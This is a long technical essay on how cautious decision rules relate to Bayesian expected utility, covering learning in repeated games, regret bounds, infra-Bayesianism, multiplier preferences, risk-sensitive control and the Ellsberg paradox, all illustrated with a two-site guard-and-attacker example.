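Game theorists say that a player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give positive probability to the strategies the other players are using. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that this is enough for learning to succeed in an infinitely repeated game. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) restate the conditions in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Each player knows her own payoffs, sees what everyone does, has independent beliefs about the others' strategies, and plays a best reply to those beliefs. She must also give positive probability to anything that can really happen. Play then comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. If the attacker can't see the guard, our defender would eventually lose about 3/4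 a night, as she would under minimax.

This is the best theorem for Soares's claim, but its condition is hard to meet. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player thinks the other will cooperate until a particular round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then always defect. The best reply to any such belief is itself a strategy of this kind, so both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. If they also allow for tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best replies are no longer among the strategies they consider possible. Leike and colleagues write that "a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment", and two players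 can't each be more powerful than the other.

John Nachbar turned this into an impossibility result in 1997. It covers games where no act is at least as good as the alternatives in every case, and where a player who can't randomise does worse by moving first than by moving second. The two-site game is one of these. Nachbar showed that no set of strategies can have all of the following properties:

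- Each player learns to predict any opponent whose strategy is in the set.
- The set still contains a strategy after a simple change, such as swapping the names of the acts.
- For every strategy in the set that randomises, the set has a deterministic one that only ever does things the first does with some minimum probability.
- Each player has a nearly best reply in the set.

Roughly, the problem is that if the set contains the defender's best plan, it also contains the plan of striking wherever her best plan leaves a gap. She would have to learn to predict an attacker who uses this second plan. She can't, because if she could predict him, she would guard the site he was about to strike, and his plan is defined so that he never strikes the guarded site.

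Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in 2001. They shifted each player's payoffs by small random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution. A Bayesian randomises only if two acts are exactly equally good, and after such a shift ties have probability zero. So rational players don't randomise in a game like matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. They also never learn to predict each other, because if they could, the player about to lose would change her move.

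Leike and colleagues avoided both results by using a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, will output 1 with a probability above a given number. If the probability is exactly that number, the oracle may answer at random. A program that queries the oracle about its own next action and then does the opposite therefore causes no contradiction, because the oracle answers with a fair coin toss and the program is equally likely to take either action. The set of strategies that programs can compute with the oracle's help contains every ordinary computable strategy and also the Bayesian best replies to beliefs over the set. This set violates Nachbar's condition about deterministic strategies. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either, because the construction doesn't allow payoffs to shift by arbitrary real numbers and the oracle can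 make two acts exactly equal in value.

The construction assumes computable games, finitely many acts, bounded rewards and a single oracle that every player consults. Wyeth and colleagues find the shared oracle hard to justify outside special cases, such as players who share a culture. No program can compute such an oracle exactly, although one can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, but it cannot determine when they have. The result shows that mutual learning among Bayesians is logically possible, but it is weak evidence that any real defender will manage it.

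A grain of truth isn't enough when the players don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesians who are playing matching pennies without knowing it. One repeats heads, heads, tails for ever, and the other always plays heads, so the player who wants the coins to match wins two thirds of the time. Either could win every round by predicting the other, but under each player's prior, any departure from its routine very probably leads to zero reward for ever, so neither tries one. Their caution comes from their beliefs, as Soares recommends, and it prevents them from collecting evidence against those beliefs.

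Leike and colleagues' remedy is Thompson sampling, where the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts on it for a while before drawing again. They prove that agents who do this converge to approximate equilibrium even in an unknown game. The method makes an agent try things it thinks are probably bad, so I would not recommend it to the defender whose large site is irreplaceable.

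### An attacker who can work out her next move

Suppose the defender learns how often the attacker strikes the large site, but does not imagine a watcher. She starts as if she had seen ten strikes, one of them on the large site, and updates her estimate of the proportion each night. She guards the large site when her estimate is above 1/4.

An attacker who knows this can work out where the guard will be and strike the other site. She loses 3 on each of the first three nights and then moves the guard to the large site. He switches to the small site until her estimate falls far enough for her to move the guard back. This settles into a cycle of one strike on the large site and three on the small one, with the guard at the wrong site every time. She loses 6 every four nights, or 1.5 a night. If she had left the guard at the large site and never learned anything, she would have lost 1 a night.

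An opponent can defeat any method, Bayesian or not, that turns the past into one definite prediction, if he can run the method too. He computes the prediction and does something else. In matching pennies, such a predictor is wrong in all T rounds, whereas the better of always saying "heads" and always saying "tails" would have been right in at least half of them.

The defender can avoid this problem by randomising, and the exponential-weights algorithm lets her do so while still learning. She starts by giving each site a weight of 1. Each morning she works out what she would have lost by guarding each site, divides each loss by 3 so that it lies between 0 and 1, and multiplies that site's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number. She then chooses a site to guard at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. The update resembles Bayes' rule with losses in place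 of likelihoods, but a Bayesian would choose the act that looks best instead of randomising.

Her regret is her total loss minus what the better fixed site would have lost against the same strikes. With K acts and T rounds,

expected regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

To prove this, we track the sum of the weights, which is always at least the best act's weight, exp(−η × that act's total loss). In each round, the logarithm of the sum falls by at least η × the algorithm's expected loss − η²/8. Adding up these decreases and comparing the total with the logarithm of the best act's weight gives the bound. Setting η = √(8 ln K / T) makes the bound √(T ln K / 2).

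Over 1,000 nights, the defender's expected regret is at most 3 × √(1000 × ln 2 / 2), or about 56. Guarding the better of the two sites every night would lose at most 3/4 a night on average, so she expects to lose at most about 0.81 a night. These bounds hold even if the attacker knows her weights and remembers everything she has done, but they fail if he sees where the guard is before he strikes.

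None of this mentions a prior, but the minimax theorem supplies one. With finitely many rounds and acts, we can treat the choice of algorithm as one move in a large zero-sum game, so

min over algorithms (max over attackers of expected regret) = max over priors (min over algorithms of expected regret).

The left side is the best guarantee any algorithm can offer, and the right side is the regret of a Bayesian who acts optimally under the worst possible prior. Suppose she is sure that each strike independently falls on the large site with probability 1/4. Every algorithm's expected loss over 1,000 nights is then 750. By chance, one site will turn out to have been the better choice, and choosing it every night would have lost about 22 less on average. So no algorithm can guarantee a regret below about 22. Exponential weights guarantees a regret of at most 56, so the value for the worst prior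 lies between these two numbers.

As in the single choice, the cautious policy is permissible under this prior but not required. A defender with this prior thinks past strikes reveal nothing about future ones, so she has no reason to run a learning algorithm.

### Worst-case rules that learn

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines learning with a worst-case rule. Its Bayesian agent has a prior over models of its environment. The agent selects the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then judges each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of those models, and follows the plan for which this is highest.

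If the defender did this with β at 0.95, she would at first consider only the attacker who isn't watching, since she gives him 99% credence. One strike on the large site lowers that to 91%, so she also considers the watcher and moves the guard, one loss earlier than the ordinary Bayesian. With β at 0.995, she guards the large site from the start. If her prior on a watcher is zero, no value of β helps.

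Cohen and Hutter's agent also has a mentor, who can choose an act on its behalf and whom it consults less and less as time goes on. They prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause an event that has not happened before. For any event within a certain limit of complexity, the agent's models include one that agrees with the true model until the event happens and predicts zero reward for ever after. Nothing the agent sees can count against that model until the event occurs, so with β close enough to 1, the agent keeps taking it into account. The probability of respecting the precedent is at least

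1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the prior probability of the doom-laden copy relative to it. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, the agent needs a β of 0.99999 to be 99% safe. This is a serious answer to the problem of the irreversible first loss, because the agent learns from the mentor what is safe and doesn't have to learn from the disaster. But it works only if the true model is among those the agent considers, and Cohen and Hutter say that the agent is intractable except with very simple models.

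Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, weakens the assumption that the true model is among the agent's hypotheses. It goes back to a series of forum posts begun in August 2020 and cited in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that an exact description of the physical world is far too complex for any agent inside it to have as a hypothesis. Their agent therefore uses deliberately incomplete hypotheses. For each act, such a hypothesis gives a convex set of probability distributions over results, instead of the single distribution an ordinary hypothesis gives. Nature may pick any distribution in the set in each round, and the choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.

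*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a city's traffic lights. Residents make a fairly constant number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. A hypothesis can fix the total number of trips without specifying the split.

Under any one hypothesis, the agent values acts by maxmin expected utility, except that the set of distributions can vary with the act. It also has to learn which hypothesis is right. Its regret against a hypothesis over T rounds is T times the highest such value, minus its expected total reward in the worst environment the hypothesis permits. A bound on this regret covers every hypothesis in the agent's class, so it doesn't depend on the prior probability the agent gave the true one.

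Suppose the defender in the two-site game considers two hypotheses. The first is that the attacker strikes the large site 10% of the time whatever she does. The second is that he may do anything, including watching her. Under the first, she can expect to lose 0.3 a night if she guards the small site. Under the second, she can expect to lose at most 1 a night if she guards the large one. The second hypothesis is true of every attacker, so a learner with low regret against both loses about 0.3 a night if the first is true too, and not much more than 1 if it isn't, even if the attacker wastes the first night to fool her.

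The published bounds show that such learning is possible at a reasonable speed. Kosoy proved that for problems with a certain linear structure, regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round tends to zero. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider class of problems. For tasks that unfold in steps over repeated episodes, an earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), where T is the number of episodes, and theirs grows as √T. A hundredfold increase in T multiplies the old bound by about 22 and theirs by 10. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could do as well.

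*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) describes the guarantee as a comparison with a learner who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will pick. This standard is modest, because a hypothesis that leaves a lot open has a poor worst case, and matching it is no great achievement. Appel and Kosoy accept this because the usual standard, the best act in hindsight, is sometimes out of reach. In some problems of this kind, regret by that standard must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Their theorems also need one of the hypotheses to be true. "He may do anything" is always true, but a defender relying on it alone would simply guard the large site.

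### Whether a broader prior would do as well

A Bayesian can reply that the defender's prior was too narrow, and that she should have kept some probability for possibilities she hadn't thought of. This is good advice, but she then has to decide what those possibilities predict, since Bayes' rule can't use a hypothesis that assigns no probabilities to the evidence.

Suppose she again rules out a watcher, but gives 1% probability to the hypothesis that each strike is a fair coin toss. Three strikes on the large site raise that probability to 56%, and she moves the guard. But an attacker who can work out her beliefs then strikes the small site until she moves the guard back. She loses about 1.5 a night in the long run, as she did when she learned a fixed rate. The extra hypothesis lets her notice that something is wrong, but it doesn't describe an attacker who responds to her.

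She does better if she assigns 1% probability to a watcher who strikes the unguarded site nine times in ten. Wasting the first night no longer fools her, because it makes this watcher less probable without ruling him out. If he then strikes the large site three times in a row, she moves the guard there. She never moves it back, because with the guard at the large site both hypotheses give a 90% chance of a strike on the small one, so she stops learning which is true. An attacker who isn't watching has only about a 1 in 81 chance of ever making her move the guard by luck, so this protection rarely leads her to move it needlessly.

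This can still fail if the attacker alternates between the large site and the small one. Each strike on the large site multiplies the odds of a watcher by 9 and each strike on the small one divides them by 9, so the Bayesian never becomes suspicious enough to move. She loses 3 every second night, an average of 1.5 a night, indefinitely. Neither of her hypotheses describes this attacker. The infra-Bayesian learner also has no hypothesis that describes him in detail, but strikes on the large site half the time soon rule out a rate of 10%. That leaves only "he may do anything", so she guards the large site.

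The Bayesian can add a hypothesis for this attacker too, and then for the next one. In the limit, she has a prior over every computable attacker, which no program can compute exactly. If her hypotheses are all simpler than her own reasoning, they still leave out an attacker who can compute her plan.

A better Bayesian reply is to treat the whole sequence of nights as a single decision. A defender who believes the attacker can predict her policy then has purely Bayesian reasons, as in the single choice, to adopt the policy with the best guarantee, which here is a worst-case learning algorithm. In the traffic example that belief would be false, because no driver is trying to exploit the timing of the lights. Kosoy doesn't suggest otherwise, and calls the opponent in such problems "just a mathematical representation of risk-aversion". A planner who wants the guarantee there wants it because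 of how she feels about bad outcomes, so if expected-utility maximisation can provide it at all, it must do so through her utilities.

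## When a utility function can stand in for an adversary

A utility function can exactly replace an imaginary adversary if he is penalised for the harm he does. Suppose he may change the agent's probabilities as much as he likes, but incurs a penalty that rises with the size of the change. An agent who chooses as if she faced this adversary makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser who keeps her original probabilities but has a more sharply curved utility function.

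### The identity

Write p for the agent's own probabilities, q for the adversary's, and u for the utility of the act she is considering, which varies with the state. Relative entropy measures how far q departs from p:

R(q‖p) = Σ q(s) · log(q(s)/p(s)), summed over all states s.

It is zero if q and p are the same, and infinite if q gives any probability to a state that p rules out. The adversary pays θ for each unit of relative entropy. The agent values the act at the lowest sum of expected utility and payment that he can reach. Economists call this way of ranking acts multiplier preferences. The identity is

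min over q of [E_q(u) + θR(q‖p)] = −θ log E_p[exp(−u/θ)],

where E_q and E_p are averages under q and p.

The right-hand side contains no adversary. It is higher for one act than for another exactly when the average of −exp(−u/θ) under p is higher, so maximising it is the same as maximising expected utility with −exp(−u/θ) in place of u.

To prove the identity, let q* be the distribution we get by multiplying each p(s) by exp(−u(s)/θ) and rescaling so that the total is 1. This moves probability towards the bad states. Substituting q* into the definition of relative entropy gives, for every q,

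E_q(u) + θR(q‖p) = θR(q‖q*) − θ log E_p[exp(−u/θ)].

Only the first term on the right depends on q. It is never negative, and it is zero when q is q*. The adversary therefore picks q*, which leaves the second term.

### A coin and a guard

A bet on a fair coin gives the agent 2 units of utility on heads and takes away 1 on tails. Its expected utility is 0.5, so she would normally accept it. If θ is 1, the adversary raises the chance of tails to about 0.95, which lowers her expected utility to −0.86. Adding his penalty of 0.50 brings the bet's value to −0.36, so she refuses it. An expected-utility maximiser with the function −exp(−u) also refuses, because heads is worth −0.14 and tails −2.72, and their average of −1.43 is below the −1 she gets by not betting.

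| θ | Chance of tails the adversary picks | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.36 |
| 0.1 | Almost 1 | −0.93 |

As θ grows, the adversary can change the probabilities less, and the value approaches the ordinary expectation of 0.5. As θ shrinks towards zero, the value approaches −1, the worst outcome. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, interpret these limits as degrees of competence in the opponent. An opponent with no competence leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a perfectly rational one produces the minimax problem.

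Even at the lower limit, the rule isn't quite maximin, because the adversary can't choose any state that has zero probability under p. An agent who is certain that the coin has two heads therefore never worries about tails. Likewise, the defender who had ruled out a watcher could not take one into account.

We can apply the rule to her problem too. She thinks the attacker will strike the large site with probability 0.1, and she is certain he isn't watching her. With θ at 1, guarding the small site is as bad as a certain loss of 1.07, and guarding the large one is as bad as a certain loss of 0.93. She therefore guards the large site, as she would for any θ below about 1.16. The imaginary adversary raises the chance of a strike on the large site from 0.1 to 0.69 if she guards the small one, and lowers it to 0.04 if she guards the large one. So her utility function makes her behave as though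 someone were watching her. An observer who saw only where she put the guard couldn't tell whether she had this utility function or gave more than a 23% chance to the attacker's watching her. This is the best case for Soares's claim that caution can go into the utility numbers.

### From control engineering to economics

Engineers found the connection first. According to *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023), Ronald Howard and James Matheson began the study of exponential criteria for sequences of decisions in 1972. A year later, *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* (Jacobson, 1973) solved the problem of steering a linear system when the cost is the exponential of a quadratic function. The best controllers were the same as those for two games without randomness, one cooperative and one noncooperative.

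A one-step example shows how a controller can treat noise as an opponent. The controller sees an error x and applies a correction a. Normally distributed noise w, with mean zero and variance σ², then disturbs the result. The cost is (x + a + w)² + a². To minimise the average cost, the controller sets a = −x/2, however large the noise is. If it instead minimises the average of exp(cost/θ), with θ = 4σ², the best correction is −2x/3.

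Suppose an opponent replaces the noise and chooses w to maximise the controller's cost minus a penalty of 2w². His best choice is w = x + a, which doubles the remaining error. Subtracting the penalty leaves 2(x + a)² + a², and the correction that minimises this is again −2x/3. In the general problem, the penalty is (θ/2σ²)w². If θ is 2σ² or less, the opponent can gain without limit by choosing a larger disturbance. In the random version, the average of exp(cost/θ) is then infinite whatever the controller does, so the exponential utility function no longer ranks the available acts.

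Peter Whittle extended the theory in 1981 to controllers that receive only noisy measurements of the system. A separate tradition, H-infinity control, limits how much a system may amplify any disturbance, including the worst. Many controllers can meet the same limit, and Glover and Doyle (1988) showed in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers* that the one that maximises a certain entropy integral is the long-run optimal controller for an exponential criterion. An engineer who designs for the worst case can therefore arrive at the same controller as one who averages over random noise.

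Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought the idea into economics in 2001. Their decision-maker has a best guess p but doesn't fully trust it, perhaps because she can't distinguish it from similar models using the data. The parameter θ measures how much she trusts p. Economists have since used these preferences to study monetary policy, taxation and asset prices.

The mathematics doesn't determine which θ is sensible. One approach, which Hansen and Sargent developed with Evan Anderson, is to judge θ by how easily someone with the available data could tell the adversary's model from the agent's own. By this test, a θ of 1 is far too low for a coin that the agent has often tossed. If the chance of tails really were 0.95, each toss would typically multiply the odds in favour of 0.95 over 0.5 by about 1.65, and ten tosses would multiply them by about 150. So an agent who still uses a θ of 1 after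 seeing ten tosses with a fairly even mix of heads and tails is guarding against a bias that she has good evidence to reject.

### The axioms behind multiplier preferences

Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, worked out which patterns of choice the formula describes. In his setting, an act gives the agent a lottery with known odds in each state, and the odds of the states themselves are unknown. Several of his axioms are routine. The agent can rank all acts consistently, small changes don't cause jumps in the ranking, and an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. Three axioms do the real work:

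- Uncertainty aversion, the taste for hedging that Gilboa and Schmeidler also assumed.
- Weak certainty independence: suppose the agent mixes each of two acts with the same lottery, in the same proportion. Her preference between the mixtures doesn't change if she swaps that lottery for another one.
- The sure-thing principle, applied to all acts, including those that pay in lotteries.

Without the sure-thing principle, the axioms describe variational preferences, which Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini introduced in 2006. An agent with these preferences values an act at

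min over q of [E_q(u) + c(q)],

where c(q) is whatever the adversary has to pay for q. If q = p is free and everything else is infinitely expensive, this is expected utility. If every distribution in a set is free and every other one is infinitely expensive, it is maxmin expected utility. Strzalecki proved that adding the sure-thing principle leaves exactly the preferences whose c(q) is θR(q‖p), provided that at least three separate events matter to the agent. The choices then determine p completely, and they determine θ once we fix a scale for u.

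This is a surprising result, because the sure-thing principle is the axiom that cautious agents usually break. It also doesn't mention entropy. The entropy comes from combining it with weak certainty independence, as the proof shows. The sure-thing principle lets us evaluate states separately and add up the results, so the agent ranks acts by the average of φ(u) under p for some increasing function φ. Weak certainty independence implies that adding the same amount k to her utility in every state never changes her ranking. The averages of φ(u) and φ(u + k) must therefore rank acts in the same way, which requires

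φ(x + k) = α(k) · φ(x) + β(k)

for every x and k. Only straight lines and exponentials satisfy this equation, and uncertainty aversion rules out the exponentials that curve the wrong way. A straight line is the case of infinite θ, where the agent trusts p completely.

### Known odds and unknown odds

When all the uncertainty is of the unknown kind, an agent's choices can't show whether she fears an adversary. Someone who fears one, with utility z for z dollars and a θ of 1, ranks every such bet exactly as someone who has utility −exp(−z) and trusts her probabilities completely. Conversely, Strzalecki points out in lecture slides on the theorem that if an expected-utility maximiser's utility function has an upper bound, we can describe her as fearing an adversary with any θ, as long as we adjust her utilities to fit.

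The two descriptions predict different choices when the agent can bet on lotteries with known odds, because the adversary can distort her probabilities for the states but can't change the odds of a lottery. Suppose she is offered a bet on a coin she knows is fair, and the same bet on a coin she knows nothing about but also gives an even chance of heads. She gains 2 if she wins and loses 1 if she doesn't. With θ at 1, the bet on the fair coin is worth 0.5 and the bet on the unknown coin is worth −0.36, so she accepts the first and refuses the second. An expected-utility maximiser who gives both coins an even chance has to treat the two bets alike, so the exponential utility function that explains the refusal would make her refuse the bet on the fair coin too.

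Strzalecki uses this difference to measure both parts of the formula. The curvature of someone's utility comes from her price for a bet with known odds, and θ then comes from her price for the matching bet with unknown odds. For example, suppose she would sell a bet that pays $100 or nothing for $50 if she knew the odds were even, and for $40 if she didn't know the odds. Her utility for money is then linear over this range, as far as one such price can show, and her θ is about $122. She acts as though the adversary raised the chance of winning nothing from 50% to 69%.

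The difference also affects whether the defender should randomise. If θ is 1 and she can randomise with known odds that the adversary can't distort, her best choice is to guard the large site with probability 0.48. This is as bad for her as a certain loss of 0.66, while always guarding the large site is as bad as a certain loss of 0.93. Like the minimax defender, she strictly prefers randomising to guarding either site for certain, a preference that curving her utility function can't by itself produce.

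Strzalecki also proved a version of the theorem that doesn't require known odds. In it, the agent faces two sources of uncertainty and trusts her probabilities for only one of them. She might be an expert on one country's weather and a novice on another's. She chooses like an expected-utility maximiser within either source, and only her choices between sources reveal that she isn't one.

Soares's claim therefore holds for this rule only if every risk is of the same kind. If the agent trusts one coin and distrusts another, the utility of $100 would have to depend on which coin produced it.

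### Why the penalty has to be relative entropy

Strzalecki's theorem also implies that we can't rewrite the variational rule as an average of φ(u), for any φ, unless c(q) is a multiple of relative entropy.

For example, under one version of the mean-variance rule that investors use, the agent scores an act by its mean minus half its variance. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that, for outcomes that don't rise too far above their mean, this score is a worst case with a different penalty on the distance from p. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and the agent compares two acts that pay the same in the third.

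| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with 0 in the third state | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.222 |
| B, with 0 in the third state | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.231 |
| A, with 1 in the third state | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.556 |
| B, with 1 in the third state | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.536 |

She prefers B when the third state pays 0 and A when it pays 1, though both acts pay the same in that state. This violates the sure-thing principle, so no utility function over these payments can reproduce her choices. Under multiplier preferences, the third state adds the same amount to the average of exp(−u/θ) for both acts, so changing the payment there doesn't change how the acts rank.

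These other rules keep part of expected utility. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz explain that a large family of them amounts to having the agent split each uncertain payoff into a fixed sum and a remainder, then apply a utility function only to the remainder. She picks the split that gives the best result, so her effective utility function shifts with the act she is judging, although the shift makes no difference when the utility function is exponential.

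### Decisions with many steps

The usual model of a long task is a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent sees the current state and takes an action. It then incurs a cost and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. In a robust version, an adversary can alter those probabilities. In a risk-sensitive version, there is no adversary, but the agent dislikes variation in its total cost.

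Osogami (2012) proved in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* that the two versions can be the same problem. Over finitely many steps, an agent that minimises the average of exp(total cost/θ) has the same best action in every state as one facing an adversary who can distort the transition probabilities at each step. The adversary's penalty at each step is θ times the relative entropy of the distorted probabilities with respect to the original ones.

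This holds because both sides of the identity can be split into steps. The exponential of a total is the product of the exponentials for each step, and the relative entropy between two distributions over whole histories is the expected sum of the relative entropies of their steps. If the agent tosses the coin from the earlier example twice with θ at 1, she can value the second toss at −0.36 whatever happens on the first, and both together at −0.71. She gets the same figure by applying the identity once to the possible totals of 4, 1 and −2.

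The risk-sensitive description is often easier to work with. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that this description has no adversary, so we don't have to decide what an adversary knows when he moves. In the robust description, that decision can change the answer, as it did for the defender with a watcher.

*Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) extended the equivalence to tasks that never end and to many other penalties. It uses convex risk measures, which score uncertain payoffs without ever penalising diversification. Every such measure is a worst case with some penalty, so at each step the agent can either apply the measure to the value of the next state or imagine an adversary who faces the matching penalty. Both calculations give the same values and the same best policy, which doesn't need to randomise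 because the adversary moves after the agent has acted.

This equivalence is weaker than Osogami's. The agent applies the risk measure afresh at every step, which generally isn't the same as having one utility function over the total reward. Even with the entropy penalty, the two differ if later rewards are discounted. Suppose a reward loses a tenth of its weight with each step of delay. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the adversary's penalties are discounted at the same rate, so the agent stays equally cautious about each step as it comes. If the agent instead has exponential utility for the discounted total, the adversary faces the full penalty at every step. Twenty steps ahead, rewards have only about an eighth of their original weight, so the adversary has much less to gain by interfering, and the agent hardly guards against it.

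Zhang and colleagues used the equivalence to build a program that learns a cautious policy from stored data without simulating the adversary. Their bound on the amount of data it needs rises steeply with caution. If a reward loses 1% of its weight with each step of delay and rewards lie between 0 and 1, lowering θ from 100 to 10 multiplies the bound by about 650,000. They don't know whether the steep rise is real or comes from their method of proof. Some rise seems unavoidable, because a very cautious agent's values depend mostly on rare disasters, and ordinary data contain few of them.

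### A budget instead of a price

Hansen and Sargent also considered an adversary who pays nothing but has to keep the relative entropy within a budget η. This is maxmin expected utility where the set C contains every distribution within η of p. It looks like a small change, and for any single decision it is one. The value of an act under the budget is

max over θ of [−θ log E_p[exp(−u/θ)] − θη].

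The agent therefore behaves as though she used the right penalty rate, θ, for each act she judges. For any one menu of acts, some θ (zero in extreme cases) would lead a multiplier agent to choose the same act. Ortega and Braun derive their penalties in this way, setting them at the level that enforces a limit.

But the right θ changes with the available options. In the bet on the fair coin, an adversary with a θ of 1 uses 0.50 units of relative entropy. Suppose we limit another adversary to that amount and vary the size of the bet.

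| Gain or loss | Value with the budget | Value with θ = 1 | θ that gives the same distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 or −0.1 | −0.09 | +0.04 | 0.1 |
| +2 or −1 | −0.86 | −0.36 | 1 |
| +20 or −10 | −8.58 | −9.31 | 10 |

With a budget, the agent refuses the bet at every size, whereas with a price she accepts the small bet and refuses the larger ones. *Decision-making under risk* (Ruscitti, Dubey and Laguzzi, 2023) lists doubling of the risk when the stakes double among the defining properties of the risk measures that correspond to a fixed set. An exponential function lacks this property because it is nearly straight over short distances. For small bets, the value at a fixed θ is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2θ. Dividing the stakes by 10 divides the mean by 10 but the variance by 100, so the caution soon disappears as the bets shrink.

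This matters for the coin of unknown bias, where the maxmin agent refused to risk 50 cents to gain 60. A multiplier agent who gives heads an even chance and values every cent equally also refuses if her θ is about $3 or less. But at that θ, she would refuse to risk $2.08 on the same coin for any prize. Rabin's argument applies to her because she is an expected-utility maximiser on bets with unknown odds. The maxmin agent, who thinks the chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, would risk the $2.08 for any gain above $3.12. The maxmin agent's attitude to small stakes is more believable, and no single θ reproduces it.

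Fixed sets also behave differently over many steps. Suppose an adversary may multiply any probability by up to 1.5, and the agent tosses a fair coin twice, each time for +2 or −1. If the limit applies to each toss, he raises the chance of tails to 0.75 both times, and her expected loss is 0.5. If it applies to the two tosses together, her expected loss is only 0.125, because he can multiply the probability of two tails by 1.5 but not by 2.25. Osogami proved that a limit on each step corresponds to reapplying a tail average, the mean of the worst outcomes up to some fraction of the probability, at each step. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) connects a broader class of such repeated measures with robust problems. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) shows that a single tail average of the total loss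 equals the expected loss under the worst modelling errors within an overall limit. A designer who wants a fixed set therefore has to decide whether the adversary's limit applies to each step or to the whole sequence, a choice that doesn't arise with a relative-entropy penalty of constant weight.

A real decision-maker may have several candidate models and trust none of them fully. Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci have given axioms for a rule that covers this case. The adversary pays according to the distance from the nearest candidate. With the entropy penalty, we can apply the identity to each candidate in turn, so the value of an act is the lowest of

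−θ log E_p[exp(−u/θ)]

over all the candidates p. If the chance of heads in the +2 or −1 bet may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst candidate gives an expected utility of 0.2. With θ at 10, distrust of that candidate lowers the value further, to 0.09. The exponential function accounts for the second reduction, but the agent still has to take a minimum over the candidates, and no choice of θ removes it.

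## Cautious preferences that no utility function over outcomes represents

An agent who takes a minimum over several probability distributions can have preferences that no utility function for money reproduces, whatever probabilities we pair it with. The best-known example uses an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent can bet on the colour of one ball drawn at random.

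| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Both times they pick the bet with known odds.

To see that no expected-utility maximiser has both preferences, let p be any probabilities for the three colours and u any utility function that ranks $100 above nothing. Then

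EU(red) − EU(black) = [p(red) − p(black)] × [u($100) − u($0)]

EU(red or yellow) − EU(black or yellow) = [p(red) − p(black)] × [u($100) − u($0)].

The probability of yellow cancels in the second line, so the two differences are equal. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers red to black must therefore also prefer red or yellow to black or yellow. Ellsberg (1961) concluded in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that people who choose in the usual way are not maximising expected utility "in terms of any probabilities whatever".

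Changing the shape of the utility function can't capture these preferences, because every bet pays one of the same two prizes. If the agent hates going home with nothing and we set u($0) to minus a million, both differences in expected utility grow by the same factor and keep the same sign. Soares's advice to write caution into the utility numbers therefore doesn't work here, as long as the outcomes are sums of money.

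Plain maximin doesn't explain the choices either, because it ranks all four bets equally when any of them may pay nothing. Maxmin expected utility explains them if the agent allows for every possible mix of black and yellow. The lowest chance of winning is then 1/3 for red against 0 for black, and 2/3 for black or yellow against 1/3 for red or yellow.

The usual choices violate the sure-thing principle. If the ball is yellow, both bets in the first pair pay nothing and both bets in the second pay $100. Under the principle, a payment common to both bets shouldn't affect the choice between them. But adding $100 on yellow turns the bet on black into one with known odds, and the bet on red into one with unknown odds. Someone who cares about knowing the odds therefore has a reason to switch. Ellsberg tried his examples on leading economists and statisticians, and reported that some, including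 Savage, kept their choices even after seeing that they broke Savage's axioms.

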